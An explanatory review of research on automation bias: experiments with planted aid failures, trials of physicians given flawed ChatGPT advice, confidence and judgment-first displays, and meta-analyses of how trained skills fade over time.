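One reason is that the two failures require different checks. To catch a missed alarm, a person has to open readings while everything seems normal. Catching a wrong diagnosis requires working out, after an alarm, which readings would distinguish the suggested fault from similar ones, and opening them. Earlier in the test, students in both groups opened only about 60 per cent of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's correct diagnoses. Practice at scanning a quiet system had not made them more thorough at checking a diagnosis.

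The lesson the students learned about the aid was also specific. During training it failed to raise an alarm twice and gave eight correct diagnoses, so they could reasonably conclude that it sometimes misses a fault but that its diagnoses are reliable. Bahner and colleagues regard this ability to distinguish between functions as desirable, because someone who stopped trusting every part of a device after one part failed would lose much of its benefit. But an instructor who plants only one kind of failure may leave trainees just as confident, or even more confident, in everything else the device does.

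A 2006 laboratory experiment described by Bahner and colleagues had already found the reverse pattern. Wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them look at the system more when the aid was silent. The other 2008 experiment, with 24 participants, likewise found that exposure to failures in training made people check the aid's advice more but did not remove the risk of following bad advice. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail. This means covering only a few failures for an alarm that either sounds or does not, but many more for an aid that can be wrong in ways its designers have not foreseen.

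### Later tests of planted failures

If the benefit is specific to the failure practised, a planted wrong diagnosis should protect people against later wrong diagnoses. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report an experiment with 88 engineering students that supports this. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before making a final error. Nine of the 44 students who had not met the earlier error followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5 per cent).

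*Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one result. Everyone practised finding faults without the aid, and only students who passed a 45-minute test of this skill took part. This preparation may partly explain why far fewer of them accepted a wrong diagnosis than in the 2008 experiment with missed alarms, although the simulation had also changed.

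The students' trust fell sharply after the early error and recovered slowly over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed high. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced the early error opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, against 92 per cent for the others. An employer who measured only trust would therefore have wrongly thought that the lesson was wearing off.

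Another experiment, from 2016, tested people a week after training, which is a more realistic delay. Its 45 participants practised for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an aid that either was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults or sometimes misdiagnosed them. They all then encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Training with missed faults again failed to protect people against wrong diagnoses, and they showed very high automation bias when the aid gave one. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the test.

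Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the same two failures without any special training. Participants used an aid that was correct for several trials and then gave either wrong advice or none. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did. When advice is missing, people know that they must work out the answer themselves. These results suggest that if an instructor has time to include only one kind of failure in training with an aid that both detects and explains faults, a wrong explanation may be the better choice, though omission errors would remain.

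Training can also improve what people do once they know something has failed. In a recent experiment on autopilots, participants who explored the system with guidance were more likely than the other groups to diagnose failures correctly, and they chose a working autopilot mode faster than an untrained control group. Participants were asked to work out what had failed, so they did not have to notice the failure unprompted, which is the harder part in most of the experiments on complacency.

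### Looking without seeing

Some people check all the information they need and still follow wrong advice. In the first of two experiments in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and another 14 worked without it. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 accepted it. Of those 18, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Only one of the 14 students without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

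These students may have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid, or they may have opened the readings out of habit without taking them in. The timing of their clicks favours the second explanation. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. This is not conclusive, because the students who caught the error may have spent the extra time thinking about the contradiction after they noticed it.

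The experiment with 88 students therefore included a memory test. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings.

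Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. Three of the four students remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been far too low. They may have glanced at the number without processing it, read it as the number they expected, or filled in a plausible value when questioned. A memory test cannot fully distinguish between these possibilities. Pilots in the earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues similarly recalled signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown them.

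Whatever the exact mechanism, an instruction to check cannot remove these errors, because the people who made them had already checked. Suppose a stricter instruction had made the seven incomplete checkers in the experiment with 42 aided students open every reading, and that all seven had then spotted the error. Eleven of the 42 (26 per cent instead of 43) would still have accepted the wrong diagnosis. A supervisor who audited the computer's log would have found nothing wrong with how those 11 had worked, so Bainbridge's objection to written logs applies here as well.

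Other training might still help. In the larger experiment, meeting one early error raised the share of necessary readings that students opened by only about five percentage points, yet it cut the rate of commission errors by more than three quarters. The small increase in checking seems unlikely to explain such a large drop in errors. Perhaps students who had caught the aid in a mistake, or had suffered from one, also read the numbers more carefully. The experiment had too few errors to test this explanation, which would mean that experience can improve the quality of checks while instructions can only increase their number.

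Changing the aid did not obviously help either. The smaller experiment compared three versions, ranging from one that only diagnosed the fault to one that also carried out the repair once the user agreed. Between 36 and 50 per cent of each version's users accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the versions did not differ reliably. Each version had only 14 users, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

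Removing the aid altogether would have sacrificed accuracy, because when it was right, students who used it diagnosed almost every fault correctly, against about 91 per cent for students who worked by hand. If people accept 43 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, they are more accurate with the aid than without it as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they often are not, but it explains why employers want to keep such aids and train people to use them better.

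### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The samples were small. In the 2008 experiment with missed alarms, one person's result could change a group's error rate by about ten percentage points. The reduction from 80 to 18.2 per cent is good evidence that planted misses help, but the true benefit could be much smaller or somewhat larger.

Most participants were students, who faced no serious consequences if a simulated spacecraft ran short of oxygen. Professionals have stronger reasons to be careful, but they also have more competing work and more experience of automation performing well, so it is hard to say whether they would make more or fewer errors than the students did.

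The automation in these experiments failed far more often than most real systems do. In the 1993 study, it failed to correct between about one in eight and nearly half of the engine malfunctions, depending on the condition. Skitka's aid was wrong about 12 of 100 events in the experiment with 80 students, and the Berlin aid missed two of the ten faults in training. A pilot or a nurse may use a system for months without seeing it fail. High failure rates keep participants alert, so over-reliance could well be worse in real work.

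The same difference casts doubt on how long the benefit of planted failures would last. Manzey and colleagues describe two opposing processes. Each correct diagnosis raises trust and makes checking seem less necessary, and skipping a check usually has no bad consequence, which encourages the user to skip more. Each failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. Twenty correct diagnoses did not wear down the checking habits of students who had met an early failure, but 20,000 might. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours in a laboratory cannot reproduce effects that develop over months or years. The longest delay between training and test in these experiments was a week.

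However, the training was brief. Skitka's explanation was part of the instructions before a five-minute practice session, and Singh's extra practice lasted at most an hour, whereas airline pilots spend weeks learning a new aircraft. No experiment described here trained people repeatedly over months with many kinds of deliberately introduced failures, so these experiments don't show how much such a programme would achieve. Results from cockpit and spacecraft simulations also don't establish what training does for physicians using language models.

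### What "cannot be prevented" can fairly mean

The 2010 conclusion holds up if it is read as saying that training does not eliminate the error. In every experiment that found a benefit, some trained people still made the error. Two of 11 students missed an alarm after practising with missed alarms, and two of 44 accepted a wrong diagnosis after meeting one earlier in the same session. An employer cannot rely on this kind of training alone where a single error could be fatal.

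Training can reduce these errors, so the conclusion is wrong if it means otherwise. Explaining automation bias to students reduced their commission errors by about a third, and experiencing a particular failure reduced the corresponding error by about three quarters. The evidence supports pessimism only about the training that organisations can most easily provide. General warnings left most students unprepared for the first time an alarm failed to sound, and the explanation that reduced commission errors had no detectable effect on omission errors. A manager who reminds staff that the software can make mistakes therefore has little reason to expect them to notice when it fails to alert them.

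These experiments do not test the broadest version of the claim, that no possible training could make up for a flaw in the equipment. Skitka's experiment comes closest to comparing training with a better design, but its display change was a single word that participants could ignore. None of the training experiments gave a group a display that made the aid's errors easy to notice, for example by placing the contradictory reading next to the diagnosis. They can therefore show how much particular courses reduced errors, but not whether the same effort spent on the display would have reduced them more.

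## Trials with AI tools: training the user and changing the display

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested trained physicians and new displays with commercial AI tools. Most of these trials used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can produce a diagnosis and a fluent explanation from a description of a patient. None of the trials described here compared trained users of an ordinary display with untrained users of a better one, so each provides only part of the answer.

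### Trained physicians who receive wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, ran three of the trials with colleagues. The most relevant to training is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, from the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to word requests to them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each. Half the physicians were given error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify.

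Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. The preprint (a version released before journal publication) reports a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

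This average covers all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that only about 70 per cent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If only those physicians lost anything, they lost about 40 points per affected case. These figures are rough because a physician who spots one planted error may start to doubt good advice too.

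The trial shows that physicians can take a fairly long course on AI and still do much worse when its advice is wrong, in this case by 14 points. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective, as José Daniel Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion*. If untrained colleagues would have lost 30 points on the same cases, the course more than halved the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it made no difference.

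The loss is harder to interpret because every physician had access to AI advice. A physician who recognised a flawed recommendation and ignored it still had to diagnose the patient without help, while a colleague in the other group could consult a correct answer. The difference between the groups therefore combines the harm of being misled with the lack of good advice. A third group with no AI would have separated these effects.

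Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that wrong information from any source misleads reasoning, so the result is not necessarily specific to automation. An experiment that Sánchez describes supports their objection. Physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether the same incorrect advice was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

The objection matters when choosing a training course. If physicians follow wrong advice because they overestimate computers, teaching them how language models fail should help. If they would follow a senior colleague just as readily, they may need practice in testing any suggestion against the patient's findings. Either way, the errors are just as serious for a hospital about to install such a tool, because it will offer advice on far more patients than any senior colleague could.

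### What trained users gain from the tool

An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, measured the benefit of ordinary access to a language model. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 60 trained physicians to use conventional resources either alone or with a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for the others. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95 per cent interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

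The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so on average they would have scored higher by copying its answers. But according to LUMS, the physicians outperformed the model in 31 per cent of cases, which Qazi said involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. To keep that advantage, employers have to help physicians recognise these cases without making them reject good advice in the others.

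In this trial too, all the participants had taken a course, and untrained physicians with the same model might have scored just as well. The abstract still presents the result as evidence of a critical need for AI education.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) might supply the missing comparison. It reports a trial in which 50 physicians received either conventional resources or the same resources plus GPT-4, with no comparable course as part of the experiment. The median scores were 74 per cent without the model and 76 with it, and the 95 per cent interval for the adjusted difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better with the model. The course may explain the much larger gain in the Lahore trial, but comparing the two trials does not establish that.

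A model may have helped the Lahore physicians more because they had much more room to improve. Those without one scored 43 per cent, compared with 74 per cent in the other trial, while those with one did about equally well in both, at 71 and 76 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the trials used different cases and the scores are means in one and medians in the other. It gives little reason to think that the course explains the difference.

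### Courses tested against no course

A few studies do include an untrained group, though their participants were not physicians. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students to read or not read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT recommendations that were wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text also made students more likely to ignore correct recommendations.

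Simply urging people to be sceptical did no better in a study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images of geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice the researchers made gradually worse. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, reports that calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

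A longer course gave a better result in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which compared 76 middle-school pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. Two days later, the workshop group scored higher on a science task done with a language model and judged the model's answers more accurately. The paper recommends teaching practical skills for working with AI as well as facts about how it works, but cautions that two hours might not produce stable expertise.

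These results resemble the laboratory findings, where practice with planted failures was more effective than warnings. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the pupils and the high-school students differed in age, task and length of instruction.

Puppart and Aru's study also shows why a trial has to count the good advice that people reject. Suppose an AI is right about 90 patients in 100. After a training course, physicians accept 40 per cent of its wrong recommendations instead of 50, but reject 10 per cent of its correct ones instead of 5. For every 100 patients, they accept one fewer wrong recommendation and reject four or five more correct ones. Some of the physicians who reject correct advice will reach the right diagnosis anyway, but the course could easily do more harm than good, and a trial that presented only wrong advice would not detect the harm.

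General distrust makes people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect. To reject only the incorrect advice, they need some way to identify it, such as knowledge of the patient's disease or a signal on the screen.

### Radiologists with long experience

The mammography experiment with invented AI suggestions gives an idea of how much expertise in the task itself can help. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each mammogram to a category of BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the supposed AI before the wrong ones appeared.

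| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would conclude that its newest radiologists were as safe as its most senior ones. When the advice was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the wrong category for about 80 per cent of mammograms. Very experienced readers made about a third fewer errors, but still gave the wrong category for about 55 per cent.

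The very experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They averaged more than 15 years of experience. People who stay in a specialty that long may differ from beginners in other ways, so the experiment cannot show that practice alone caused their advantage. Still, these radiologists had presumably spent most of those years learning to read mammograms, and that skill may have given them a firmer opinion to weigh against the AI's suggestion. A 20-hour course about AI cannot teach that skill.

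In the press release, Dratsch suggests showing users the system's confidence level, teaching them how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment did not test any of these measures.

Sánchez describes a smaller study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The readers' unaided performance provides the comparison that the Lahore trial lacked. However, the researchers had included an unusually high number of AI errors, so the study is a poor guide to how often readers miss cancers this way in practice.

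### A signal for each recommendation

The Lahore group's third trial changed the display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations either alone or with a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation, shown with a traffic light. Both groups could consult recommendations for six cases, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

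According to the trial's public registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies generate confidence scores for the recommendation, and the average determines the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it is above that but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

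Physicians with the additions scored 7.6 points higher in diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to about as large as the whole loss in the earlier trial. If all of the gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each. But physicians may also have gained by trusting good advice more. They saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we cannot tell from this trial which one helped.

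This is good evidence that a display can help people who have already had training. The registration required physicians to have at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output, and the new display still improved their scores. But the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the display would help untrained physicians more, or whether it works only for people who have learned what such a signal means.

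The trials do not show that the display removes about half of the harm from wrong advice, because the 7.6 and 14.0 points come from different comparisons. The 14.0 points are the difference between physicians with flawed advice and physicians with error-free advice. The 7.6 points are the difference between two groups that both had flawed advice. Nobody in the display trial received only correct recommendations, so the harm that the display had to undo is unknown. The trials also differed in their participants, the version of ChatGPT and the minimum length of training. Even without these differences, the confidence intervals would be consistent with the display removing anything from less than a tenth of the harm to all of it.

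### When the signal is wrong

A traffic light is also automation, and it can fail. The models that rate a recommendation were probably trained on much of the same text as the model that wrote it, so they may make the same mistakes. One of the three raters in the Lahore trial, GPT-5.1, was rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The rule for the colours is also weak because it compares the models' stated confidence with a measured accuracy. If ChatGPT is right 85 per cent of the time and three overconfident models rate a wrong diagnosis at an average of 90, the light will be orange.

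How much this matters depends on how people respond to the colours. Suppose physicians without a light accept 50 out of 100 wrong recommendations. With a light, they accept 10 per cent of the wrong recommendations marked red and 90 per cent of the others, because the absence of red reassures them. If the light marks 80 of the 100 red, they accept 26. If it marks only 30, they accept 66, which is more than they would without the light. Under these assumptions, the light helps only if it marks more than half of the wrong recommendations red, and most of the wrong recommendations that physicians still accept have a reassuring colour.

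The trial may have made the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, and another model may easily recognise a mistake inserted into otherwise sound advice. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the cause may be a misleading symptom or a gap in the medical literature that also misleads the other models. A hospital would need to measure how often the light turns red for such errors.

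According to the registration, standard safety warnings stay on the screen even when the light is green, but a constant reminder may have as little effect as the word "Verify" had in Skitka's experiment.

Explanations of the AI's reasoning are another popular addition to the display. Sánchez warns that many come from a separate method that only approximates this reasoning after the AI has made its prediction, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may then raise trust in the AI's advice even when the advice is wrong.

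### Confidence displays in aviation

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a similar idea with pilots two decades earlier, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, and the right response depends on whether the ice is on the wing or the tail. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a decision aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

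Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing instruction with design. An instructor could teach the aid's overall reliability in a briefing. Pilots would then know that the aid will sometimes be wrong, but not when, whereas the display helps them decide about the approach they are flying. The comparison still favours design, because one number is very little training. A good course might have taught pilots which conditions cause the aid to make errors, or let them practise recovering after they had relied on it when it was wrong.

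The form of the advice also matters. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, the pilots using them performed worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

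A pilot who reads that the tail is icing up still has to choose a response, and while choosing may notice that the diagnosis does not fit how the aircraft is behaving. A command removes that step. The experiment had only nine pilots per group, but it suggests that a designer might make wrong advice less harmful without knowing which advice is wrong, which a confidence display cannot do. In medicine, the equivalent might be a tool that flags an abnormal potassium level and leaves the diagnosis to the physician.

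### Asking for the person's judgment first

Another design hides the AI's opinion until the physician has recorded their own. This should leave the physician with an independent judgment to compare with the AI's advice, and make it harder to adopt that advice without thinking.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order in which 70 clinicians and an AI gave their opinions. The AI gave its assessment before the clinician in one version and after the clinician in the other. It then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each view. In the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when it went second and 75 per cent with their usual resources. Clinicians did clearly better with either version than with their usual resources,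 but the two versions did not differ significantly.

Recording a judgment first may still be useful despite this result. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, so clinicians who deferred to it would usually have been right. Judgment-first designs are meant to protect people when the advice is wrong, and the average scores provide little information about those cases. To test the protection, a trial would have to plant errors in the AI's advice and vary whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first. The synthesis may also have reduced the difference between the versions, since it showed clinicians any disagreement whichever opinion came first.

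People may still change a plan after seeing AI advice, even if they wrote the plan down first. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Whether that is a success depends on how many of the changes were improvements. All of the workers wrote a draft first, so the study cannot show whether they would have deferred more without one. The drafts do record what each worker thought before seeing the advice, so an employer could use them to check whether the tool corrects mistakes or introduces them.

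### The trial that would answer the question

A direct test would randomly assign physicians to a good course or none, and to an ordinary display or an improved one, making four groups. The course should include practice with planted failures as well as lectures, since a weak course would make design look better than it is. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI (2026)* describes a somewhat similar pilot, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then used a chatbot in an exercise.

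The figures below are invented, and show the share of wrong recommendations that each group might accept.

| | Ordinary display | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 60% | 30% |
| Good course | 40% | 25% |

With these results, the course would prevent a third of the errors on the ordinary display, but it would not make up for the poorer design, because untrained physicians with the improved display would still make fewer errors. The course would also help much less with the improved display, preventing 5 errors in 100 instead of 20. If trained physicians with the ordinary display had accepted only 30 per cent, training would have made up for the poorer design, at least for these errors and on the day of the test.

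Such a trial would be large but feasible. The Lahore display trial, with 72 physicians, estimated the display's effect to within about six points either way. If scores varied as much in the crossed trial, 144 physicians would be enough to compare the course alone with the display alone at the same precision. Measuring how much less the course adds once the display has improved would take 288 physicians at that precision.

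The cases would also need careful design. Some should come with no advice, so that researchers can separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. In others, the AI should make errors that the improved display fails to flag, or miss something about the patient without giving any warning. The first error should come after a long run of correct advice, because physicians who see errors in half of their cases have an obvious reason to stay alert. The schedule should also resemble a working day, since the Lahore physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and a busy outpatient doctor may have much less.

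The researchers would test everyone again on new cases several months later, after the physicians had used their assigned display in ordinary work without a refresher. By then the physicians may have forgotten much of the course, and those with the improved display may have stopped noticing the colour of the light.

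## Retention studies: how fast trained skill fades

None of the laboratory experiments on over-reliance waited more than a week between training and test, but an employer who pays for a course needs its effects to last for months or years. Researchers have measured how long people retain many other skills after training, from typing to landing a simulated spacecraft, and three reviews have combined their results.

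### How researchers measure the loss

Retention studies use different tasks and scores, so reviewers convert each result to an effect size called d. They take the average score after the break in practice, subtract the average at the end of training, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If newly trained operators average 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, and average 70 six months later, d is −1.

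If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.38 puts the average person after the break at about the 35th percentile of the newly trained group, and a d of −1.4 puts that person at about the 8th.

A percentile shows a person's rank, not how much of the skill they have lost. A d of −1.4 is a fall of 14 points if the standard deviation is 10, but less than three points if the newly trained operators all scored close to 80, with a standard deviation of 2. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) seem to confuse rank with the amount of skill lost in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, the best-known review of the subject. They write that after more than a year without practice the average participant performed at less than 92 per cent of their earlier level, but a d of −1.4 means that about 92 per cent of newly trained people would outperform that participant.

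### What the reviews found

Arthur and colleagues drew 189 results from 53 articles, most of them laboratory studies. They summarize the loss as growing from −0.01 just after training to −1.4 after more than a year, but their table does not show a steady increase. Its value for intervals of more than a year is −1.27, based on only three results, and the value closest to −1.4 is for intervals of three to six months. People tested after one to three months had lost less than people tested within a week. Time cannot restore a skill, so this is probably because the studies with short intervals used different tasks from those with long ones.

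In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same period but included only procedural skills, which are learned physical actions such as typing or giving CPR. The right-hand column shows the results for accuracy.

| Time without practice | 1998 review, all skills (d) | Tatel's repeat, accuracy of physical skills (d) |
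|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | −1.01 | −0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | −0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | −0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | −0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | −1.12 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | −2.51 |

The two analyses differ sharply on the first week, when physical skills lost very little. Tatel suggests that the 1998 figure is larger because that review included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. The figures for long intervals are weakly supported in both columns, since the −2.51 is based on only seven results and the −0.18 on only two.

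Another review, which covered only training relevant to employers, found an average d of −0.38 across 111 results. Losses were between −0.24 and −0.84 for intervals longer than a day, and there was no clear linear relationship between time and loss. As Tatel points out, the review had no results for intervals longer than 180 days, so it cannot show whether job skills have leveled off or faded further after a year.

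The largest review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), appeared in *Psychological Bulletin* and grew out of Tatel's dissertation. It covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, again only for physical skills. It fits a line through all the studies instead of sorting them into time bands. On average, people lost 0.08 standard deviations a month on accuracy measures, and 0.06 on both speed measures and measures that combined speed and accuracy.

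The review also compares these losses with the gains from training. People had lost half of the gain after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for combined measures. Tatel's dissertation gives the share of the gain remaining at each point on the line.

| Time without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 months | 52% | 72% | 61% |
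| 12 months | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 months | none | 12% | 16% |

In the 1998 review, accuracy faded about three times as much as speed. The newer analysis finds a much smaller gap, with monthly losses of 0.08 and 0.06 that do not differ reliably. In the table, the gain in accuracy disappears sooner partly because training had improved accuracy less than speed.

These figures are averages over very different skills, so they would be a poor forecast for any one skill. Time without practice accounted for only about 5 to 15 per cent of the real differences between results. Nearly half of the intervals were shorter than a week and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year, so the later rows depend on few studies.

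Accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory tasks, and performance tended to hold up better on complex tasks than on simple ones. Real-world tasks are usually more complex, so Tatel could not tell whether realism or complexity made the difference. People also seemed to lose less when their instructions matched the scoring, for example when they were told to be accurate and were scored on accuracy. This probably reflects how people balance speed against care at each test more than how much skill they have kept.

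If skill at real-world tasks fades more slowly, professionals may keep more than the table suggests. But their first attempt may be worse than the table suggests, because many retention tests consist of several attempts and people relearn during them. An average over ten attempts hides a poor first one. Tatel gives the example of CPR, where the first compressions may decide whether the patient survives.

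### Does the habit of checking fade too?

The 2025 review excludes tasks without a substantial physical component, such as visual search, so it leaves out much of what people need to catch a machine's errors. The participants who missed engine failures in the 1993 flight task could operate the controls well, but they failed to look at the gauges.

In the 1998 review, skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones, with an average d of −1.15 against −0.75. Knowing how to check a diagnosis may therefore fade faster than knowing how to work a valve. This is only a hint, because a nurse with years of experience knows far more about patients than a student knows about a list of syllables.

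Training against over-reliance also has to change what people choose to do, which a retention test does not measure. A year after training, a clinician might still remember how to verify the software's advice but have stopped doing it months earlier. None of the three reviews gives a separate figure for this kind of training.

The habit of checking may fade faster than the skill. Both weaken without practice, but each time the machine is right, people also have less reason to think checking is necessary. However, the Berlin students kept up their checking through 20 correct diagnoses. An employer could measure the habit directly by planting a harmless error in ordinary work one, three and six months after a course and counting how many people catch it.

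### What slows the loss

The simplest protection is to train people beyond the point where they first get the task right, which psychologists call overlearning. Arthur and colleagues could hardly test it, because only 30 of their results included how much extra practice people had. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of skill retention for the MITRE Corporation, describes several experiments that tested it. In one, 80 students learned to balance on an unstable platform. Four weeks later, those who had done 200 per cent extra practice balanced better than those who had stopped at first mastery. In another, people flew simulated space missions, and those who had trained for 60 trials lost twice as much skill as those who had trained for 120.

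The benefit of extra initial practice may not last. When students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight, the eight-hour group did better at first, but after two years the groups performed equally well. Extra initial practice can therefore delay the need for a refresher, but an employer should not count on it to replace one.

In 1972, Sitterley and Berge had people steer a simulated spacecraft from launch into orbit and handle emergencies on the way, then tested them after one to six months without practice. Steering held up moderately well until about the third month. Performance on emergency procedures deteriorated strongly after only one month and dropped sharply again at four. A single refresher run improved performance, and five restored proficiency.

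The faster loss of procedural skill matters for rare events because ordinary work does least to refresh it. A pilot steers on every flight but may never use an emergency procedure. An earlier experiment on instrument flying also found that, after four months, losses were larger on procedures than on keeping the aircraft on its path.

Refresher training can work without reproducing the whole task, which helps employers who cannot book a full simulator every few months. In a follow-up experiment by Sitterley in 1974, people landed a simulated space vehicle after four months. A group that had rehearsed with static material instead of a moving display had no crashes and no significant loss of skill. However, in a 1976 study of US Army personnel, refresher training improved performance on some tasks but not others.

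The table above gives a rough idea of how often to hold refreshers. If each one restored accuracy completely and the loss then started again at the same rate, staff would have about 20 per cent of their original gain left just before a yearly refresher. The low point would be about 52 per cent with a refresher every six months and about 68 per cent with one every three months. Quarterly refreshers cost four times as much as yearly ones, and whether they are worth it depends on the consequences of a failure just before a refresher, when skill is lowest.

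Testing can itself refresh a skill. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task during the interval, including in earlier retention tests. An employer who tests staff halfway through the year therefore both learns who needs help and slows the loss of skill.

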